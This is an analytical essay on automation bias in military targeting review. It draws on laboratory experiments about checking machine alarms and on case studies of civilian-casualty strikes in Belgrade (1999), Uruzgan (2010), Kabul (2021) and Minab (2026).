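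In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. They came to ignore most of them when only 10 per cent were correct, and acted on nearly all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were correct. In the second experiment, participants could open a heat image of the container that always gave the right answer, but opening and reading it took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies.

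The table compares how well participants responded to alarms when they had the image to the best result expected without it. That result comes from either ignoring or accepting every alarm.

| Alarms that were correct | Best expected result without the image | Correct decisions with the image available |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

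Access helped a great deal when most alarms were false, because people checked nearly all of them. It helped less when 70 per cent of alarms were true. When 90 per cent were true, participants did slightly worse than if they had accepted every alarm unseen, even though opening the image would have given them the correct answer in eight seconds. Most people in that group checked some alarms, but the most common response was to accept the alarm without opening the image.

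This result is awkward for target review because Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found that Lavender's lists were also 90 per cent accurate. If reviewers behave like these participants, they will open the evidence least often when they believe a list is accurate.

### The cost of checking

One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. A simple version of the account has four quantities: the chance *p* that the machine is wrong, the chance *d* that a check would reveal the error, the loss *L* from accepting a wrong answer, and the cost *c* of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

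p × d × L > c.

A rough calculation shows when checking an alarm was worthwhile in the chemical plant task. Participants gained two points for a correct decision about an alarm and lost two for a wrong one, so catching an error improved their score by four points. They also earned 1.5 points for each supply order, and those without the heat image placed about one every 10 seconds when at least half the alarms were false. In the eight seconds a check took, they could therefore have earned a little over one point from orders. If 90 per cent of alarms were correct, a check gained an average of only 0.4 points (0.1 × 4), so participants who wanted the highest score should have accepted the alarms without checking. If half were correct, a check gained an average of two points and was worth the time.

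Some of the evidence fits this account well. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants an additional task, so checking an alarm took time away from that task. Participants then accepted most alarms unchecked when 70 per cent were correct, and ignored many more when only 10 per cent were correct. In the life-support simulation, students completed 98 per cent of the necessary steps when a check needed only two readings, but 91 per cent when they also had to adjust the system and watch the effect.

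Other results do not fit. When only 10 per cent of alarms were correct, participants checked nearly every one, though they could have scored more by ignoring them all. In the third experiment, the researchers lengthened each check from about eight seconds to 14, and participants checked only slightly less. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find a mistake more forgivable if they made it by following a machine than by ignoring it. In the plant, following a false alarm only meant reworking a good container. In targeting, the same reluctance to ignore the machine could lead to an attack on a civilian, though knowing this might make reviewers more careful than the participants were.

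The account suggests how a command can discourage checking without forbidding it. A high daily quota leaves less time for each check, and a claim that the system is 90 per cent accurate leads reviewers to expect fewer errors. A wrong approval mainly harms the people in the building. A reviewer who never learns of the mistake, and whose superiors count only approved targets, has little personal reason to spend an hour looking for it.

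### Explanations that make checking easier

If the effort of checking matters, an explanation should help when it makes an answer easier to check, and do little when it only makes the answer sound more reasonable. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they do not let people verify the answer. People can check a path drawn through a maze by tracing it, but many explanations provide no similar way to check the answer.

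Target displays could contain either kind. If a label says "rocket launcher" and the screen shows a sharp, dated picture with the launcher outlined, a trained analyst can check the label in seconds. If a score comes with the words "frequent changes of address", the analyst learns why the score is high but cannot check what the moves mean without finding out why the person moved.

An explanation can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. The students could see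 the photograph throughout, but the explanation was about the detector in general and didn't help them decide whether a particular photograph contained a soldier.

A good confidence score can help people decide which answers to question. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common, while seeing an AI system's answer and confidence score. For a given level of AI accuracy, people made better decisions when the confidence scores more clearly separated the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Because participants could see the dots, they could use their own judgement when the AI's confidence was low.

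### Command decisions, cockpits and mammograms

A machine can describe a situation or also recommend what to do about it. Two studies that Manzey and colleagues review suggest that people find recommendations harder to resist than descriptions. In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 experiment, people made simulated command-and-control decisions. Every kind of aid improved their decisions when its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, their decisions were less accurate than those of people with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best option.

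Sarter and Schroeder found something similar in 2001 with pilots whose aircraft were icing up in a simulator. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them how to respond. When the aids were wrong, pilots often followed them even though the aircraft's movement contradicted them. Both aids did harm in these cases, but the one that recommended a response did more. A screen that pairs a detected vehicle with a weapon resembles this second aid more than a plain box on a video does.

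The Berlin experiment with 42 students complicates this. Some students received only a diagnosis, some also received recommended actions, and some had a program that would carry out the actions once they approved. In these groups, 43, 50 and 36 per cent respectively accepted the false diagnosis, and the differences were not significant. Each group had only 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

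A machine's errors can mislead even experienced people who have the source in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists, who had trained for years to read such images, to assess breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave far fewer correct assessments when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced ones did, although they were less affected than the beginners.

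People may follow a machine even when they know other evidence is more reliable. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulation experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. The researchers told participants that the gauges were completely reliable and that the computer's prompts were not. Some participants still followed wrong prompts that the gauges contradicted. When the gauges showed an event but the computer gave no prompt, participants with the computer were also less vigilant than those without it.

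### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence on future officers. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They answered after 7 or 10 seconds. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

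The comparison group came from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. The researchers selected 702 participants aged 25 or under who had been to university. To measure reliance on wrong advice, they used only the easier pictures, in which people could see all three features and check the answer.

Cadets switched to the AI system's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all rounds, and the public did so in 9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for factors such as age, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

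Cadets also paid more attention than the public to an adviser's test record. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. So a note about testing can affect how people use advice, if they know how to interpret it.

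Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and exposure to AI can improve judgement, but acknowledge they cannot prove that these caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right compared with 52 per cent for the public, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

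A second finding, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, is probably misleading. According to the paper, the rounds counted were those in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the 519 expected if every easy round with AI advice was included (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them). Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably given the same answer already.

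### Does it help to see the evidence first?

People probably catch somewhat more of a machine's errors if they see the evidence and give their own answer before the machine does. The most direct comparison comes from Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with imaginary sick aliens. People who answered first followed less of the bad advice, especially when they were in a hurry, but they still followed more than a third of it.

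The cadets and the public all answered before they received advice, which may partly explain why they seldom changed their answers. Nobody in that study saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the order mattered. In the Berlin life-support experiments, everyone who had the program saw its diagnosis before the readings. Thirteen of the 14 students without the program found the right fault, so most of those with the program would probably have found it too if they had made their own diagnosis first. They could then have compared their own answer with the program's false one.

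Answering first takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, which loses much of the time the machine was meant to save. People may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

Having analysts judge the intelligence before they know the machine's answer is also harder to arrange for targets than for aircraft pictures. A commander could show an analyst the four pieces of intelligence without the label "militia depot" and ask what the cold store is used for. But if analysts only ever see places that software has nominated, they know the machine's answer before they open the first image. A folder assembled to support the nomination also reveals the answer through what it includes and how it describes it. The review is harder still for a person on a list, because an analyst would have to read through months of calls without knowing why the software had flagged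 that person.

### Warnings and experience

Warning people that a machine can be wrong does not seem to be enough. All the students in the Berlin experiments received that warning, and many still accepted the false diagnosis. Raja Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and can influence teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

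Seeing a machine actually fail works better. In the experiment with 88 students, half saw the program give a false diagnosis at the start. When it gave another at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the program longest, students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Those who had seen it fail slowly regained trust in the program over 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

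*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that these students had practised for about four hours and passed a 45-minute test before taking part. The benefit was therefore in addition to that of ordinary training. The 2010 review's conclusion now seems too broad, at least if training includes letting people experience the machine's mistakes.

However, experiencing one kind of error may help people catch only that kind. Bahner and colleagues let some participants discover during training that the program sometimes failed to raise an alarm. When it later missed a fault for the first time, only 18 per cent of them overlooked the fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only heard that failures could occur. But the experience made no difference to how many accepted a false diagnosis. By analogy, a unit that has watched Maven overlook tanks in the snow may become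 better at looking for missed tanks without becoming more sceptical of the labels Maven gives to the objects it does find.

Reviewers of targets may also have few chances to learn from failures. A student found out within about a minute whether a repair had worked. If a military rarely counts the civilians it has killed, as Israeli officers reported of Gaza, an analyst could approve hundreds of people as targets and never learn of a mistake by the system.

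### What no experiment has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested trained targeting staff on real target folders under a wartime workload. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and its participants were cadets on an introductory course in international relations. They recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, and suggest studying teams to learn what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in a system than it deserves.

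Professional analysts might do better than the people in these experiments because they know their region, can consult colleagues and understand that a mistake may kill someone. But they may work with the same system for months, while the participants used theirs for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this difference affects their results.

The evidence in the experiments was also unusually good. The heat image in the chemical plant was always accurate and always settled the question, and an aircraft's tail either matched the guide or did not. Intelligence about a target may be old, mistranslated or incomplete, and a reviewer who opens all of it may still not know whether the target is military. Checking then takes more effort and achieves less than it did in the laboratory. On the cost-of-checking account, people should therefore check less.

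The simplest comparison is also missing. Researchers could give one group of analysts nominations with only labels and scores, give another group the same nominations with the full folders, and count how many wrong nominations each group rejected. The chemical-plant experiments come closest, but their participants were students, the task involved containers, and the students could always get the answer within 14 seconds.

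## What went wrong in the Belgrade, Uruzgan and Kabul strikes?

The people who decided on three American air strikes that killed civilians had very different access to source intelligence. In Belgrade in 1999, they had a target folder and outdated databases. In Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010, the commander relied on radio messages about drone video. In Kabul in 2021, staff watched live video for hours. People proposed these targets, but reviewers of machine-nominated targets could run into the same problems.

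### How the CIA found the wrong building in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The CIA had meant to propose a target about 300 metres away, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The fullest official explanations are *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), from the CIA's director, and *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), from the diplomat who briefed the Chinese government.

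The CIA knew the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. Officers consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the headquarters, so one officer estimated where number 2 should be. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. Soldiers use similar techniques to work out a rough position on land, but Tenet told a congressional committee that nobody should use them to aim bombs.

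Reviewers then treated the estimate as a fact. CIA staff reviewed the nomination in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building, and the finished package contained no warning about the location. Reviewers at the Pentagon and at European Command, the American headquarters for the region, assumed that the location was accurate. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified alongside Tenet that the target folder did not describe the method. He said that the Pentagon would not have struck on the basis of that folder if it had known the method. Hamre was speaking in hindsight, but his claim is plausible, because a reviewer who read about the method could have asked how the streets were numbered without any special skill.

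The reviewers asked whether the directorate was a lawful target and what a strike would achieve. They also noticed a sports facility nearby and scheduled the attack for around midnight, when the facility would be empty. But according to Hamre, reviewers did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right during the approval process.

Past success made people less likely to ask such a question. Pickering said everyone involved had high confidence in the procedures because they had produced so many correct locations. The students in Berlin who accepted a false diagnosis after 18 correct ones had a similar reason for confidence.

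### Circular confirmation

The embassy had moved in 1996 from a site about four miles away, but every American military and intelligence database that listed it still had the old address. American officials had visited the new building. Its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned it in passing, but nobody entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Managers often cut database work first when resources were short, and the people who did it got little credit.

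Staff checked the area around the target against a list of places that forces must not attack, and found no embassy listed there. The list had the embassy's outdated address because its compilers had not built it independently of the target databases, which contained the same error.

European Command also checked the target's coordinates, but only by comparing the data sheet with what an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in a database. Tenet and Pickering both called this process circular. The two sets of coordinates could match without anyone establishing which organisation occupied the building.

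This kind of circular confirmation occurs when a check seems to support a claim but depends on the same source as the claim. It can make a long review almost useless. If each reviewer misses one protected building in ten, three reviewers with independent sources would all miss the same building only once in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three search one database that lacks a tenth of the protected buildings, they will all miss that tenth, however carefully they search.

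The organisations also relied on each other to check the target. "Everybody assumed that there would be another check someplace else," Tenet told the committee. The CIA had never before assembled an entire target package by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so. It sent the package to the Pentagon and to European Command at the same time. Hamre said that the review that should have taken place in Washington did not, and that staff there took the package at face value when it came back from Europe looking complete.

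### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer did suspect a mistake, because he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate's headquarters a block away. His job had nothing to do with targeting, and he had heard about the nomination by chance.

On 4 May, he called an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening, he found information that tended to support his memory. But he did not pass it on before leaving for two days of training, and he did not know that the building was on the strike list. He learned it was on the list when he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, hours before the attack. He could not reach the first officer, so he called another, who told him the aircraft was already on its way.

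The people in Naples later said they took him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Recollections of what he said differ. Staff from the House intelligence committee interviewed him and the officers he had called, and the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, said it looked like simple miscommunication.

The officer did not suspect that the building was an embassy, but evidence that the directorate was somewhere else was enough to undermine the nomination. Hamre said that officers at the headquarters had the authority to stop a strike, and had stopped others during the campaign when contradictory data arrived late. In this case, nobody there recognised that they had such data.

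Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the system would have been just as faulty if the call had succeeded. The officer knew about the discrepancy only from something he happened to remember, and no step in the review would have led anyone to consult him.

### What the Uruzgan commander heard about children

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were travelling through Uruzgan. American special forces and Afghan troops had landed near the village of Khod that night, and intercepted radio calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. American helicopters then destroyed the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

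The captain commanding the ground force received information about the vehicles through several people. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat window. A member of the drone crew in Nevada read the messages aloud, and the pilot chose what to relay by radio to an air controller beside the captain. The screeners could not speak to the air controller or hear what the pilot told him.

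It is not entirely clear whether the ground team had any pictures of its own. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes a Los Angeles Times investigation describing the team as "unable to see the convoy". The journalist Andrew Cockburn writes in *Kill Chain: The Rise of the High-Tech Assassins* that troops on the ground did receive the video, but that one of them called it "crap, full of static and crackling". Either way, the captain had to rely mainly on what the pilot said.

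Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US Army. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, quotes McHale's report and its transcripts at length, so readers can compare the screeners' messages with the pilot's.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the ground team |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 to 5:38 | At least one child, then two children, near one vehicle | "Two possible children" |
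| 5:40 to 5:41 | A man helped a child into the vehicle | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew thought they saw a struggle |
| 7:10 onwards | The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the troops | Nothing about this assessment |
| About 7:38 | 21 men, no women and two possible children, later changed to one adolescent | The same, but with the children described as in their "early teens" |

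The crew had disliked the first reports of children. The drone's camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners, whose job was to study the video, were quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot later told McHale that he used the word "possible" when the crew was unsure of something the screeners had reported. The air controller could not tell that this doubt came from the crew and not from the screeners.

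Later, the air controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without asking the screeners, the camera operator guessed that they were about 12, and the pilot passed this on. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The word "children" might have made the captain hesitate, but by then it had become "adolescents", whom he and his team regarded as potential fighters. The dead included boys aged three and four, according to Cockburn.

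According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the investigation found that the crew led the captain to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The transcripts suggest a slightly different account, since the pilot did mention possible children to the air controller. But he left out how sure the screeners had been at first, and the captain never learned that the crew and the screeners disagreed.

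The screeners made mistakes too. They reported no women, although there were several in the group, and they eventually agreed with the lower count of one adolescent. So even a perfect relay of their reports would have given the captain a partly false picture.

### The vehicles that were driving away

The message about the vehicles' direction, which was not passed on, may have mattered more than the reports of children. The captain thought the vehicles were going around his position to surround it and would reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. In fact, they had been about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and were about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked.

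The pilot told investigators that treating the movement as an attack was "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops on the ground. A former brigade commander on McHale's team thought a conservative call meant not firing. Both men wanted to be cautious, but the pilot considered only the danger to Americans. By withholding the screeners' assessment, he also made that choice for the captain.

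The captain's request for aircraft also became more alarming as it was passed on. He had made it as a precaution, and his headquarters called it an "AirTIC", an informal term derived from "troops in contact". The helicopter base received it as a plain "TIC", meaning that troops were already fighting. One of the pilots believed the team was about to be overrun. According to Cockburn, the crews heard about 21 men and three weapons but nothing about adolescents or children.

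### Two officers with the same video

Officers at several headquarters watched the drone's video and drew opposite conclusions from it. At Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, arrived shortly after 8:00. He read the messages, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A colleague measured 12.8 kilometres on a map. Cowan advised that he saw no hostile act or intent and insufficient grounds for an airstrike. He also reasoned that, with such a poor picture, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be quite young.

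Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer at Bagram air base, looked at the same video and concluded, without consulting a map, that the vehicles were approaching Khod. He telephoned Kandahar and made it clear that he wanted a strike. When an investigator later pointed out that a symbol in the corner of the picture showed the direction of travel, Benton admitted that he had missed it.

Staff at the Kandahar headquarters decided instead to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The captain did not know this and went ahead with the attack. To call him, the staff had to type a message to the drone crew, who would radio the air controller, who would ask the captain to switch on his satellite phone. The captain insisted that he had told Kandahar he was about to attack. An officer there insisted just as firmly that they would have stopped him if he had. Investigators could not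 settle the question because the transcripts they received ended at 6:50 (Geographical Imaginations).

The captain had some source intelligence of his own, and it misled him. His team could listen to insurgents' radio calls, in which two groups talked about joining forces. The air controller suspected that one group was in the vehicles, but neither he nor the captain could confirm this. The calls were evidence that fighters were gathering somewhere, but not that they were in these vehicles.

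U.S. Forces Afghanistan concluded that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed the headquarters for failing to give the captain evidence and analysis that would have shown this. Four officers received reprimands, and two junior officers received milder admonishments.

### Hours of live video in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed at least 182 people at Kabul airport. Three days later, a drone fired a missile at a car in the city. The military said it had disrupted another attack, but witnesses soon disputed this, according to SDPB's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022). The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

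Staff had followed the car, a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours because intelligence had warned that attackers would use a car of that kind. They interpreted Ahmadi's actions in light of that warning. For example, they thought he was loading explosives, but the New York Times found that he had probably been loading containers of water. The pictures fit either interpretation because they showed the containers but not their contents.

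The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that an official investigation attributed the deaths to mistakes in carrying out the operation, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. Investigators could see a child in the video about two minutes before the launch, but he stressed that this was not obvious and that a viewer had to be looking for it.

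This resembles the experiment in which students opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. But unlike the staff, the investigators could replay the recording, were not expecting an imminent bombing, and knew that children had died. It is therefore hard to say how likely a fresh viewer would have been to notice the child in time.

### Which sources would have helped?

The main problems were outdated records in Belgrade, information lost as it was passed along in Uruzgan, and a misreading of raw intelligence in Kabul. The kind of access that would have helped differed from case to case.

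| Strike | Access likely to have helped | Access unlikely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | The method used to find the building, and people who knew the city | Satellite images, or another search of the same databases |
| Uruzgan | The screeners' own messages, with a map of the vehicles' movements | The video alone, or the intercepted radio calls |
| Kabul | Independent information about the driver | More hours of the same video |

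In Belgrade, analysts looked at satellite images of the building and saw no flags, seals or other markings, so the images seemed to confirm that it was an office block. A link to the database entry would not have helped a reviewer. Similarly, a reviewer of the invented cold store could follow a link from the label "militia depot" to a database entry, find the same words there, and feel reassured. A useful link would lead to whatever the analyst had used to assign the building's function, with its date.

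In Uruzgan, clear video might have shown the captain the children, but Benton's mistake suggests it might not have shown him that the vehicles were leaving. Infrared pictures from about 14,000 feet also made it hard to tell women from men. The screeners' messages would have given him an expert reading that contradicted the pilot's, and a map would have let him check it. He might still have attacked, since he also had the radio calls and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. But it would have been much harder to describe vehicles driving away from him as an immediate threat.

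In the Kabul strike, staff already had the raw material but needed evidence from other sources, such as who Ahmadi was and where he worked. A second analyst who had not heard the warning about the Corolla might have described the containers more neutrally, but could not have ruled out explosives from the video alone.

Such checks were easiest to arrange in Belgrade, where planners had weeks and the target was a fixed building. Tenet wanted people who knew a city to examine every proposed target there and sign off on it. Hamre agreed in principle but warned that this would be much harder in a big war, noting that American forces had processed 2,000 strikes a night during the 1991 Gulf War. He was more confident that such people could help compile the list of places not to attack, which they could do before anyone proposed a target.

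## Why did review not stop the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. As in Belgrade, someone working for the American government had the correct information, but the target database did not contain it. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a separate tool. Later reviewers left the building listed as a military target. Before the war, senior commanders received warnings that the intelligence behind their target list was years old, but went ahead.

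Almost all of this comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. The officials agree about the outdated record but say little about what individual reviewers had on their screens.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall was built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Independent. The New York Times (2026) also found from the images that the watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had been opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

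Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, calls the changes in the imagery subtle. Some were, since a base can also have internal walls and a sports field, and an analyst who saw only those might reasonably have left the entry unchanged. The missing watchtowers and the public entrances are harder to reconcile with a naval facility.

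A reviewer could also have found the school without satellite images. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how much material about it was public, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer who had only the name of a naval base and a set of coordinates would not have known the school's name, and would have had to start from the location, for example by looking up the coordinates on a public map.

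The school was connected to the Guard. AP (2026) reports that it was one of more than 30 schools with the same name, set up for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others were local children with no such connection. An analyst who still associated the site with the Guard was therefore partly right. But American doctrine defines a target by its function, and by 2026 the building was being used as a school.

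### A note that target developers never saw

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied Central Command with a code that labelled the school building a military target. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. This may help explain why nobody corrected an entry for a minor naval site.

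The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that staff use to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. An American official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery was not shared widely enough among the agencies and military staffs, and the people developing targets did not know that the building was a school.

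The accounts differ on what the analyst had found, and the analyst's note is not public. According to The Decoder's summary, the analyst noticed changes at the site, while AP's official says that the analyst identified a school. A note that mentioned only new walls and entrances would have given a reader reason to check the database entry again, but a mention of a school would have been direct evidence that the entry was wrong.

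The number of independent sources for the story is also uncertain. Bloomberg published a longer reconstruction in September 2026 that describes the same note, and the Los Angeles Times report probably came from Bloomberg, since it includes the DIA's response to a question from Bloomberg. AP's official may be a separate witness, or may have learned about the note from the same investigation. The accounts do not contradict each other on the main point, that the note existed and the target database did not include it.

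Under the Joint Chiefs' rule, an observed change in a target's function should prompt new vetting. The rule did not help here because it works only if the observation reaches the people who maintain the list.

### Reviewed again, with old images

According to The Decoder, reviewers later looked at the building more than once, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery they used was seven years old.

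If the imagery was seven years old at the time of the strike, its age cannot fully explain the mistake, because the wall and the play area were already there in about 2019. The analyst who wrote the note had seen changes at the site that year. The reviewers may have looked at a picture that showed a school and still seen a base, like the students who opened every reading and accepted a false diagnosis. They may also have confirmed the old code without studying the picture. Alternatively, the seven years may run from an earlier review, in which case the image was from before 2019 and may have shown fewer of the changes. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct.

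Repeated reviews can make a weak entry look stronger. If analysts followed the usual practice and marked the folder "revalidated" after each review, an officer who opened it would have seen a series of recent approvals that may all have rested on the same old image.

### MIDB and MARS

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency plans to replace it with the more automated Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but The Decoder reports that the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticised long-standing deficiencies.

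Signs of trouble predate the Minab strike. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly but spoke generally about the thorough analysis its assigned analysts carry out.

A database that depends on manual entry needs enough people to maintain it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

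MARS might not have prevented the strike. It is not publicly known whether its designers would have connected it to the tool that held the 2019 note. If they had, MARS would have held two conflicting descriptions of one building. A reviewer would have known about the conflict, but a person would probably still have had to decide between the descriptions.

### The warnings before the war

Senior commanders were warned in messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to three sources in a July 2026 CNN report relayed by Common Dreams. Officers nevertheless added the targets to a strike list shortly before the attack.

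The CNN reporter Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the warnings were in critical databases and concerned potential targets in Iran for which the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources also said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

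As far as the reports show, the warnings were about the age of the intelligence, and none mentioned a school in Minab. They gave commanders reason to doubt the whole list but did not identify the wrong entries. A commander who rejected every target with old intelligence would have lost many valid ones. But the senders also proposed vetting the targets again, and for a fixed building the first step would have been to look at a recent satellite image.

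Commanders had one understandable reason to hurry, because the opening hours of a war offer surprise, and officers or equipment at a headquarters may be gone a day later. This is an argument for striking the listed buildings that held them, but a weaker one for striking every structure in a compound before anyone has checked what each is for. The attackers could have returned to the doubtful buildings later, and the New York Times found that the naval base was hit again about two hours after the first strikes.

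Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision to proceed "inexcusable", noting that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. The anonymous sources might have their own reasons to blame commanders, particularly if they work for an agency that supplied the data. Still, three of them described the warnings to CNN, and Cohen reports no denial that they existed.

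It is unclear whether the outside agencies vetted the school before the strike, because commanders can skip that step. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether this included formal vetting. If it did, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which votes on imagery, had perhaps the best chance of noticing the school. Investigators were examining the NGA's work in March.

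### The strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Staff started calling parents to collect their children after news arrived that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, according to AP. Many children were still waiting when the missiles came. Airwars (2026) reproduces the account of a teacher who said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and another hit less than a minute later.

The missiles appear to have hit what they were aimed at, which points to an error in the intelligence rather than a fault in the weapon. Amnesty International (2026) found that the school had taken a direct hit, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring Guard compound. The DIA's code covered the school building itself, so the mistake was already in the record when officers prepared the strike, and a review of the intelligence might have caught it.

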